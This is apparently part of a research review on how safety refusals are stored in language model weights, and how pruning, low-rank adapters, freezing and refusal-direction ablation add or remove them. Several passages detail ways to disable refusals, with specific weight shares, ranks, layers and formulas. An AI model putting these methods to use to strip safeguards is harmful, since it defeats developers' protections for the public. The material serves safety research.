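This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.01. Wei and colleagues then took the weights with the highest safety scores and dropped those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. They call the remaining weights safety-critical neurons, though each "neuron" is a single entry in a weight matrix.

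Their second method looks for directions instead of entries. For each matrix, it finds the output directions that carry most of the signal when the model refuses, and those that carry most of it when the model follows ordinary instructions. The part to remove is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s\,W$$

where Π*ₛ* keeps only the main refusal directions and (*I* − Π*ᵤ*) deletes whatever lies along the main directions for ordinary instructions. Subtracting Δ*W* from *W* is a low-rank change, so an adapter could store it.

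Wei and colleagues measured attack success as the share of 100 AdvBench instructions that the model did not recognizably refuse. On plain requests, the rate was 0 before they changed the model. It rose above 90% when they set fewer than 3% of the weights to zero, and also when they removed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions (about 2.5%) in each matrix. Average accuracy on six reasoning and comprehension tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7B model.

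The edit most relevant to rank, also one of the mildest, removed the top 6 safety directions after protecting the top 96 directions for ordinary instructions. It raised attack success on plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at 58%. The edit involved no harmful fine-tuning, and by the formula above, its rank is at most 6 in each matrix.

The separation step was essential for preserving accuracy. When Wei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring safety weights without it, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the single most important safety direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 38%. Safety and general ability overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, so an adapter on the MLP might weaken refusals with less damage to other abilities. That is a guess, because they compared the weights and did not test adapters placed on only the MLP or only the attention matrices.

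These percentages warrant caution because attack success was measured by phrase matching, the accuracy tests can miss a loss of fluent prose, and both models came from one family. Although 3% is a small share of the whole model, in Llama 2 7B it is about 194 million weights, almost ten times as many parameters as rank-8 adapters train when applied to every attention and MLP matrix.

### A band of middle layers

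Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, searched for whole layers instead of scattered weights. They compared a model's internal states for pairs of requests. In the first few layers, the states for a harmless and a harmful request were about as similar as those for two harmless requests. Over the next short stretch of layers, the states for the harmful request became distinctly different. The pretrained versions, before safety training, showed no such gap.

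To find where the stretch of layers begins and ends, researchers multiplied the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. Llama 2-Chat 7B normally refused 169. Scaling layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised the count to 297. Starting at layer 7 instead gave 268 refusals, and starting at layer 5 gave 189. The upper edge is less sharp. When scaling started at layer 9, stopping at layer 14 gave 237 refusals and stopping at layer 13 gave 227. The same procedure identified layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, 6 to 11 in the 18-layer Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 Mini.

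Li and colleagues then froze the band and fine-tuned everything else. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 6% of the AdvBench instructions before training on 1,000 harmless examples, 44% after training with nothing frozen, and 10% after training with the band frozen. Across the four models, freezing the band reduced the average rise from 25.5 percentage points to 3.5. MMLU scores hardly differed between the two kinds of training. Freezing the layers before or after the band gave little or no protection, and sometimes left the model less safe than freezing nothing.

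Other researchers place safety in different layers. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) puts the updates most critical for alignment in layers 25 to 30, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that another group identified entirely different "safety layers" in Llama 2-Chat. Li and colleagues' finding about pretrained models also looks doubtful. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three pretrained models, and these separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as classifiers trained on the chat versions (scores of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Much of the ability to tell the two apart seems to come from pretraining, and safety training may mainly connect that ability to refusal.

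### What freezing protects

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on ordinary instruction data and froze a growing share of the weights in order of safety score. With 10 training examples, freezing 67% of all weights cut attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing the same share cut it only from 94% to 89%. Removing a particular 3% of the weights disables refusals, but freezing 67% did not stop the model from losing almost all its refusals when it was trained on 100 examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

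The two studies fine-tuned at very different strengths, which could explain some of their disagreement. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 7B answered 94% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In the one by Li and colleagues, the same model answered 11% after fine-tuning on 1,000. But Li and colleagues also used their own training data to test the method of Wei and colleagues, freezing scattered weights in the same proportion as their band of layers. Llama 3 8B Instruct then answered 44% of harmful requests, the same as with nothing frozen. Freezing whole layers protected safety better than freezing scattered weights when the training was equally strong. Li and colleagues think the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety.

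The protection weakened as Li and colleagues mixed in harmful examples. Lee and colleagues trained on harmful examples only and left every layer outside the frozen region trainable. The table lists the results for Llama 2-Chat 7B, which all three groups tested on AdvBench. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Study | Frozen part | Training examples | Nothing frozen | Part frozen |
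|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights | 10 harmless | 53 | 23 |
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights | 100 harmless | 94 | 89 |
| Li and colleagues | Layers 6–14 | 1,000 harmless | 11 | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Layers 6–14 | 1,000 harmless, 50 harmful | 26 | 8 |
| Li and colleagues | Layers 6–14 | 1,000 harmless, 200 harmful | 94 | 68 |
| Lee and colleagues | Layers 6–14 | 100 harmful | 87–99 | 90–100 |

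The groups counted refusals in slightly different ways, and the ranges in the last row cover three training runs. Even so, the results clearly show that freezing helps while the pressure against refusals is weak and stops helping once it is strong. Freezing the published band did no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, both in the last row and in the other three models for which Li and colleagues had published a band.

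Lee and colleagues tested the idea more strongly by freezing much more of the model. In each of six models, they froze every layer up to about the depth at which restoring the original state brings refusals back. In Llama 3.1 8B, they froze layers 0 to 17, or 18 of 32, which cuts the adapter's parameters by 56% at the same rank. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusals from over 90% to 1% or less. In the other five models, refusals also fell, to 3% or less.

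Lee and colleagues repeated the overwriting test on the Llama model trained this way. Refusals now came back at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15, and the damage was in the layers the adapter could still change.

In all six models, Llama Guard 3 labelled fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen. The effect was small in Llama 3.1 8B and large in OLMo 2 13B, where the unsafety score fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. The share of answers that were safe but contained no recognizable refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning.

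Freezing the layers also preserved refusals when there were fewer harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its refusals after 10 harmful examples but had lost them by 25. After training on a mixed set of 100 examples, it still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8 to 14% when 15% were. A fine-tuning provider could freeze layers to guard against accidents, such as a few bad examples in a customer's data, but this would not stop a customer who chose how many harmful examples to include.

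### One layer in gpt-oss-20b

Freezing most of a model's layers limits an adapter to the few that remain, so it matters how few it needs to undo safety training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that an adapter on a single layer was enough to undo the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. They mention this briefly and don't compare layers. They stopped their harmful fine-tuning runs once a classifier labelled more than 60% of the answers harmful, so the model may still have refused some requests.

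Rosati and colleagues' defence had to cover more than one layer to resist adapter training. It alters selected weight matrices before release so that the model behaves as before but collapses under ordinary training. Protecting one layer didn't preserve the safeguards, even though an adapter on one layer was enough to remove them. Even with several layers protected, they prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by making the model larger, using resources that grow in proportion to the model's size. They recommend such defences for preventing accidental loss of safety, but say they give little protection against well-resourced attackers.

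If the single-layer result holds for other models, a few hundred thousand parameters in the right layer may be enough to remove safety training, and an adapter spread over 32 layers changes many more layers than it needs to. These experiments don't show which single layers would work, or whether the attention or the MLP matrices matter more. Some researchers have compared where to place adapters that add refusals, but an adapter that removes them may not need the same layers.

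### Why a critical region can be easy to damage and hard to guard

A search can find the weights that refusals depend on, but freezing those weights may not preserve the refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever one number in its state is above zero, and layer 8 raises that number from 0 to 3 when a request is harmful. Deleting the few weights in layer 8 that do this removes the refusals, so a search for critical weights would find a very small region. But if layer 8 is frozen during fine-tuning, an adapter on layer 20 can still learn to subtract 4, which lowers the number to −1 and makes the model comply.

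The removal experiments of Wei and colleagues show that damage to the removed region is sufficient to lose refusals. Freezing that region works only if the damage is also necessary, and their freezing results count against this. Lee and colleagues compare this with research on editing facts in language models, where the layer in which a method locates a fact is often not the best one to edit.

Wei and colleagues propose that the region's small size may explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily, and that its size could measure how brittle a model's safety is. The first proposal fits their removal experiments better than their freezing experiments. If fine-tuning worked mainly by damaging the critical 3%, freezing those weights and many others should have prevented most of the loss. Small size does make refusals easy to delete by editing the weights directly, but it probably isn't the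 main reason fine-tuning removes them. A model with 30% safety-critical weights might lose its refusals to an adapter just as quickly. Testing that would require models with similar refusal rates but critical regions of different sizes, and Wei and colleagues had only the Llama 2-Chat family.

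## Adding refusals with low-rank updates

Researchers have also used low-rank changes to add refusals to models that lack them. If a rank-1 change to each matrix can add refusals, refusing doesn't need many directions in the weights, and removing refusals may not either. These experiments have to check that the model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful ones.

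### The safety tax on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Training a model to do this often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers usually add another round of safety training. That extra round tends to lower the model's scores in maths and science, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without weakening its reasoning. They used three open-weight models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each training example contained a harmful request, a one-sentence thought saying that the model should not answer, and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data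 and LoRA for ten, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after each pass. By default, the adapters had rank 1 and covered only the MLP matrices.

Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to harmful requests from StrongREJECT and from BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA, and two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP.

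LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It also kept their reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning lowered it. With LoRA, the 14B model did slightly worse on the programming tests, the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, and the 7B model improved slightly. Small differences are hard to judge because the results are plotted without a table of scores, but the pattern was the same on both sets of harmful requests.

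Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that full fine-tuning changes far more than refusals require. In most layers of the 14B model, the change to each weight matrix had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. LoRA needed only one direction per matrix to add refusals, so most of the other directions were probably unnecessary for refusing and may have disturbed the reasoning.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison may be unfair to full fine-tuning, because they used the same learning rate for both methods. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* used a rate 50 times lower for full fine-tuning, after finding that high rates tend to make the model forget other abilities. Part of the safety tax that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured could come from a learning rate that was too high.

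Some of the apparent loss in reasoning was probably also due to refusals. The usual software for the programming tests starts each answer with a line announcing a solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused.

### Rank 1, one MLP matrix and the middle layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapters on the 14B model to find the smallest that worked. For each setting, they plotted the copies saved after the ten passes and compared the Pareto frontiers, meaning the copies that no other copy beat on both safety and reasoning.

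Rank 1 had the best frontier on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. The training setup used α = 16, so the multiplier α/*r* was 16 at rank 1 and would be only 1 at rank 16. With the Adam optimizer, the first step at rank 1 would then be about four times as large as at rank 16. Comparing whole frontiers reduces the effect of this difference, since an adapter that takes smaller steps can catch up in later passes. The difference could still affect the finding that rank 1 is better than higher ranks, but not the finding that rank 1 is enough, which doesn't depend on how the higher ranks performed.

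Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. The MLP has three matrices. The up projection widens the layer's state, the gate projection computes a multiplier for each widened entry, and the down projection narrows the result. Adapters on the up projection alone did about as well as adapters on all three, and better on the two programming tests. Adapters on only the gate or only the down projection did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't know why the up projection works best, and they left attention-only adapters to future work.

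The 14B model has 48 layers. Rank-1 adapters on the up projections of layers 17 to 32 matched adapters on all layers for AIME and GPQA, and did slightly worse on programming. Adapters on layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 did noticeably worse. The middle and late groups share eight layers, so the middle group's advantage must come from including layers 17 to 24 instead of 33 to 40.

In Llama 2 7B, rank-1 adapters on the up projections of 16 layers would have 241,664 trainable parameters (16 × 15,104), or about 0.004% of the model's weights.

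### Why spare rank could do harm

To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simpler model, a single matrix that maps inputs to outputs. The matrix starts as Θ_base, which perfectly solves a base task representing reasoning. It is then trained on a second task, representing refusal, whose perfect solution is Θ_ft. The inputs of the two tasks lie along different directions, but each task's inputs also contain a little noise along the other's directions.

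If full fine-tuning runs until the loss stops falling, it replaces Θ_base with Θ_ft, and the model completely forgets the base task. This happens because Θ_base responds to noise in the refusal inputs, producing small errors that training removes by erasing Θ_base.

LoRA can change only *r* directions. Suppose the refusal task needs *r*_ft of them. An adapter with fewer can't learn the task fully. An adapter with more has Δ = *r* − *r*_ft directions to spare, and training uses them to erase the Δ strongest directions of Θ_base, since that is the only way left to lower the loss. The damage to the base task then satisfies

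$$\text{base loss} \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})} + \text{a negligible term}$$

where *C* is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them, which is the same as its stable rank. (The singular values are the strengths of the matrix's separate directions.)

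For example, a rank-8 adapter that learns a one-direction refusal task has seven spare directions. If the base ability has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound on the damage is 7/118.5, or about 6% of *C*. If the intrinsic dimension is 15.5, the bound is 45%. In simulations, many ranks worked well for both tasks when the intrinsic dimension was 118.5, only a narrow range did at 15.5, and none did at 1.2.

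The theory predicts that LoRA is best at adding a simple behaviour to a model with complex abilities. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume, rather than measure, that reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension. The analysis also assumes that training continues until the loss can fall no further. Training for ten passes through a refusal dataset may end long before an adapter starts using its spare directions to erase other abilities.

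They tested the prediction on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning. But the model was also several times smaller than the others, and larger chat models gave a different result.

### Refusal training on ordinary chat models

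Mou and colleagues trained four chat models to refuse about 4,000 harmful requests, each worded as a jailbreak. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same refusals, and with full fine-tuning on a mix of the refusals and 12,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers to the WildJailbreak test set that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe, and the percentage accuracy on MMLU.

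| Model | Measure | Before | Full, refusals only | Full, mixed data | LoRA, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe answers | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| | MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| | MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Unsafe answers | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| | MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
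| Qwen2.5 14B | Unsafe answers | 29.6 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| | MMLU | 75.5 | 45.2 | 74.7 | 73.3 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone removed nearly all unsafe answers, but the Llama and Mistral models became almost useless on MMLU. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Their scores of 9% and 6% mean that they usually didn't name an option. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found frequent refusals of harmless requests.

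LoRA models refused somewhat fewer harmful requests than fully fine-tuned models but lost little performance on other tasks, although Mistral's MMLU score fell by more than three points. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on maths problems dropped from 71% to 60% after full fine-tuning on refusals, but only to 70% after LoRA.

The training objective mattered too. With DPO, LoRA lowered Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe answers only from 40% to 29%, while full fine-tuning on the same safety data lowered them to 16%. An adapter that adds refusals easily under one objective may do so poorly under another, just as the removal of Gemma 2's refusals depended on the objective.

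These results weaken the explanation that LoRA preserves only complex abilities like reasoning. One could reply that maths and programming are complex abilities in chat models too, and that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the small Qwen model on simpler reading tasks. Without a measurement of intrinsic dimension, it's hard to tell whether this reply successfully defends the explanation or just adjusts it to fit the results.

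### Are the new directions separate from the old ones?

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by how its weight changes are oriented relative to the original weights. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix with the eight strongest of its change, computing the similarity of every pair (0 means the two directions are at right angles). The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts refusals in a separate subspace, where they don't interfere with other abilities.

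A value below 0.1 is not far from chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values would be around 0.04. The original matrix also responds to thousands of directions outside its top eight, and the adapter can still interfere with those. The high value for full fine-tuning is more informative because it shows that training changed some of the directions the model uses most. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, using other measures, also found less overlap for LoRA in most matrices, but the reduction was sometimes small.

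Their other measurements support the idea better. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights by a larger total amount than full fine-tuning did. Yet it shifted the model's internal states less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. Safety training should act mostly on harmful requests, as LoRA did here. The results also show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its side effects.

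Mou and colleagues also tested ranks from 4 to 20 and found that rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks weakened the gain in safety, and very low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more. The multiplier α/r alone could produce this pattern. If α stayed at the reported 16, the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 0.8 at rank 20, so training took larger steps at lower ranks.

Each trained weight change had the same rank as its adapter, and none of its directions were negligible. This shows that an adapter uses all the directions available to it, but not that refusals need them.

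Mou and colleagues report in an appendix that rank 16 worked best on Qwen2.5 14B, and they conclude that larger models need higher ranks. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results at rank 1 on a model with the same architecture and size. They trained on plain requests, while Mou and colleagues used 15 types of jailbreak, and learning to refuse many disguised requests may take more directions than learning to refuse plain ones. The studies also differ in training length and in whether the model had learned to reason, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

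### A better starting point at the same rank

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that ordinary LoRA can miss the directions that matter for safety. Their method, SAILS, chooses those directions before training begins.

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as privacy. The researchers found the features that differed most between safe and unsafe responses, combined their directions into a small set, and initialized *B* with this set instead of the usual zeros.

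They trained rank-16 adapters on the pretrained versions of three models, using about 11,500 safety examples plus some ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of test responses that a judge model rated safe. The last column gives the results for the developers' own chat versions, which went through RLHF.

| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAILS | Developer's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
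| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

Wang and colleagues try to explain why LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning at safety training, but in their own results the two are within two points of each other. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman for the claim, but that paper found the two about equal. The larger gap is between SAILS and the other methods. SAILS beat LoRA by 7 to 9 points at the same rank, so rank wasn't what limited LoRA.

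The mathematical argument for the method is less convincing. Wang and colleagues prove that if safety occupies *r* directions, the average difference between safe and unsafe states recovers only one of them. But the proof doesn't cover LoRA, which trains *r* directions by gradient descent.

Another possible, simpler explanation for the gain is that a nonzero *B* lets both matrices learn from the first step. The test of the method's components compares the new starting point with the ordinary one but not with random directions of the same size, so it doesn't show whether the choice of directions matters. Wang and colleagues also report that the chosen subspace shifts during training, so the final adapter doesn't stay exactly within it.

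On Gemma 2 2B, adapters on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave the best result, 96.8%. Adapting a single layer worked almost as well, giving 95.4% for layer 5 or 15 and 96.2% for layer 20. Adapting all 26 layers gave only 92.4%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise from layers that carry little information about safety.

### A different rank for each layer

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, restore refusals to a model that has lost them in later fine-tuning, without training it again. They fine-tune the original, safe model on 500 harmful examples and subtract the resulting weights from the original ones to get a safety vector. Adding the whole vector to a damaged model restores refusals but can harm other abilities, so they keep only part of it in each layer.

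To choose that part, they run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model and record the output of each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the outputs into directions of different strength. If direction *i* has singular value σᵢ, its share of the total is *p*ᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσ². They then keep the smallest number of directions *r* for which

$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \log p_i}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i} > \eta$$

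where *n* is the number of directions in the decomposition and η is a threshold. Suppose η is 0.8. A matrix whose outputs spread evenly over 10 directions would keep 9 of them, and one whose outputs spread evenly over 40 would keep 33.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to classify news stories from data that included harmful examples. It then refused 4% of AdvBench requests. Adding the full safety vector raised the refusal rate to 51% but cut classification accuracy from 86% to 69%. With the reduced version, the model refused 100% of the requests and its classification accuracy was 85%.

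A second test added refusals to the undamaged chat model. Ordinary safety training against jailbreaks raised the model's AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98% but lowered its score for following detailed instructions from 82% to 35%. Adding only the selected part of the same change also raised refusals to 98% but left the instruction score at 82%, so the improvement in refusals could be separated from the damage to instruction following.

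It's less clear that refusals need a different rank in each layer. The selection rule counts the directions active while the model refuses, so it may also count directions used for grammar and vocabulary. Wei and colleagues, whose method inspired this one, removed the directions for ordinary instructions before counting. Zhou and colleagues don't, so their ranks may be higher than refusals require. Their ablations vary the threshold and the weights of the directions but don't test one fixed rank for all layers.

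Those ablations show that strength can partly replace rank. At a threshold of 0.5, the model regained few of its refusals. When Zhou and colleagues gave the strongest directions more weight, the model became almost as safe as the original, with a small loss in the quality of its other answers.

### From adding refusals to removing them

A developer who adds refusals to a model by adding (α/*r*)*BA* to its matrices could remove them by subtracting the same product. Subtracting it is a change of the same rank, so if rank 1 was enough to add the refusals, a rank-1 change to each of those matrices is enough to remove them. An attacker who had only the merged weights wouldn't know *B* and *A*, but training might find the same change or another that works.

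This guarantee doesn't apply to models like Llama 2-Chat, which learned to refuse through long training that could change every weight. The closest evidence for such models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained refusals out of a model and reversed the sign of the weight change to get a safety vector. Adding part of that vector restored refusals in other damaged versions of the model. Losing and regaining refusals therefore seem to involve some of the same directions in weight space.

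Removing refusals should be easier than adding them in one respect, because only a model that learns to refuse has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models can already make this distinction, so rank 1 may be enough to add refusals because the adapter only has to connect the distinction to a refusal. But removal could also be harder, because a new refusal mechanism needs only one route from recognizing harm to declining, while an attacker may have to block several routes that ordinary safety training created.

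The comparison between ranks is less likely to carry over from adding refusals to removing them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman preferred rank 1 because it did the least damage to reasoning for a given gain in safety. An attacker may accept more damage, so a rank that is too high for adding refusals could still work well for removing them. The best layers may also differ, since the middle layers were best for adding refusals, but Lee and colleagues removed refusals with adapters confined to the upper layers.

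A direct test would add refusals to copies of one pretrained model at rank 1, at rank 16 and with full fine-tuning. Researchers would then train the refusals out of each version at several ranks. If removing them took a higher rank in the fully fine-tuned version than in the rank-1 version, the way a developer adds refusals would affect how large an adapter an attacker needs.

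## How many dimensions refusal occupies

Rank-1 adapters can teach a model to refuse, and rank-16 adapters can remove most refusals from many chat models. These results don't show that refusal takes up only a few dimensions inside the model, because the rank that is enough to break a behaviour is a different quantity from the dimension of that behaviour. For the same reason, needing a high rank wouldn't prove a high dimension. A small invented model shows why the two can differ.

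### One edit that silences five detectors

Suppose an MLP contains five separate harm detectors, for requests about weapons, fraud, malware, drugs and stalking. Each responds only to its own kind of request. The matrix *W* that writes the MLP's output has one column per detector, which holds what that detector adds to the layer's state. All five add something along the same direction *u*, a vector of length 1, and the model declines whenever the state contains enough of *u*. Now replace *W* with

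$$W' = (I - uu^{\top})\,W$$

The row *u*ᵀ*W* gives the amount each detector writes along *u*, say 3, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The edit sets all five amounts to zero and leaves what the detectors write in other directions unchanged. The difference between *W'* and *W* is −*u*(*u*ᵀ*W*), a column times a row, so it has rank 1. This rank-1 change stops the model from refusing any of the five kinds of request.

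The state of this model's detectors is described by five numbers, one per detector. All five signals pass through the direction *u* on the way to the decision, so changing that one direction is enough to remove the model's refusals. Success at rank 1 therefore shows that refusal has a bottleneck, but not how many mechanisms feed into it.

The same model shows that needing a high-rank edit does not necessarily mean refusal occupies many dimensions. Suppose an attacker can change only the matrix that feeds the detectors, where each detector has its own row of input weights. To keep all five from firing on any input, the edit must cancel five independent rows, so its rank is 5. The decision still depends on one number, the amount of *u* in the state. The attacker needs a higher rank only because this matrix acts before the five signals merge.

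Training can miss a low-rank solution that exists, as ordinary LoRA training did with Gemma 2 9B. Harmful examples teach compliance, but also a style and a format, which may take up some of the adapter's directions.

### Intrinsic dimension

A more careful definition of dimension comes from a 2018 paper by Chunyuan Li and others. Instead of training all *D* weights of a network, they trained a short list *z* of *d* numbers and computed the weights from it:

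$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights and *P* is a fixed random matrix with *D* rows and *d* columns. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest *d* at which the network reaches a set standard, usually 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

*P* must be random because if experimenters could choose the subspace after finding a solution, they could always pick the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights, and every task would have dimension 1. A random subspace contains a solution only if solutions are common. When a task imposes ten independent linear conditions on the weights, ten random dimensions are generally enough and nine are not, regardless of how many weights the network has.

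In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and others applied this method to pretrained language models. By training about 200 parameters, they reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Hu and colleagues cite both papers as an inspiration for LoRA.

The rank experiments on harmful fine-tuning don't measure intrinsic dimension, because an adapter's directions are not a random subspace of the weights. The main studies of refusal directions don't measure it either, since they examine internal states. So they can't tell us whether removing refusals would take 200 numbers, or 20, or 20,000. Success at rank 1 hardly narrows this down, since even rank-1 adapters can have half a million trainable parameters. (Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the term "intrinsic dimension" for a matrix's stable rank, which is a different quantity.)

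### The evidence for a single direction

The best-known argument that refusal is low-dimensional comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. At every layer and at several positions in the prompt, they averaged a model's internal states over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, which gave many candidate vectors. For each model, they kept the candidate that best turned refusals off and on in a separate set of prompts without changing other behaviour much. This is the model's refusal direction, written *r* when scaled to length 1.

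In the first test, they erased this direction from the model's state *x* at every layer and every word:

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top}x$$

The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without the direction, they refused far fewer, and Llama Guard 2 labelled many of their answers unsafe. The second test used 100 harmless instructions, and adding the direction at one layer made the models begin to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

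Erasing the direction from the states is equivalent to editing every matrix that writes to the state, using the same edit as in the invented model with *r* in place of *u*. In Llama 2 7B, this changes 65 matrices: the attention output and the last MLP matrix in each of the 32 blocks, and the matrix that converts words into vectors. Each change has rank 1, and all of them share one output direction. A rank-1 change per matrix can therefore be enough to remove most refusals from an ordinary chat model, which none of the experiments with trained adapters had shown as directly. Wei and colleagues instead removed up to 2.5% of the directions in each matrix, choosing them separately for each one.

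Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with other attacks using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another test set, and judged success with its classifier. The table gives success rates in percent. A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

| Model | Original | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
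| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama 2 results give reason to doubt that one direction carries all of refusal. With its default system prompt, the edited 70B model still resisted about 95% of the requests. Since the edit keeps *r* out of the state altogether, the remaining refusals must have depended on something else. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the model families. An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so this resistance gives developers little protection.

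Removing the direction had small side effects. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU, ARC and grade-school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points, sometimes upward. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so the direction may represent a more general caution. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. They describe their work as an existence proof and say their method for finding the direction is probably not the best one.

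### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for better directions and found many. Instead of averaging states, they trained a vector by gradient descent. The training rewarded a vector if removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and it penalized other changes in the answers to harmless requests. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the trained direction worked about as well as removing Arditi's and lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA 40% less on average, so part of the earlier loss of accuracy was due to an imprecise direction.

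They then trained several vectors at once, all at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to work as a refusal direction too. These mixtures form a cone. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although performance in Gemma 2 2B fell off beyond four. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller Qwen models did. The researchers suggest that a wider state (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model) leaves room for more distinct refusal directions.

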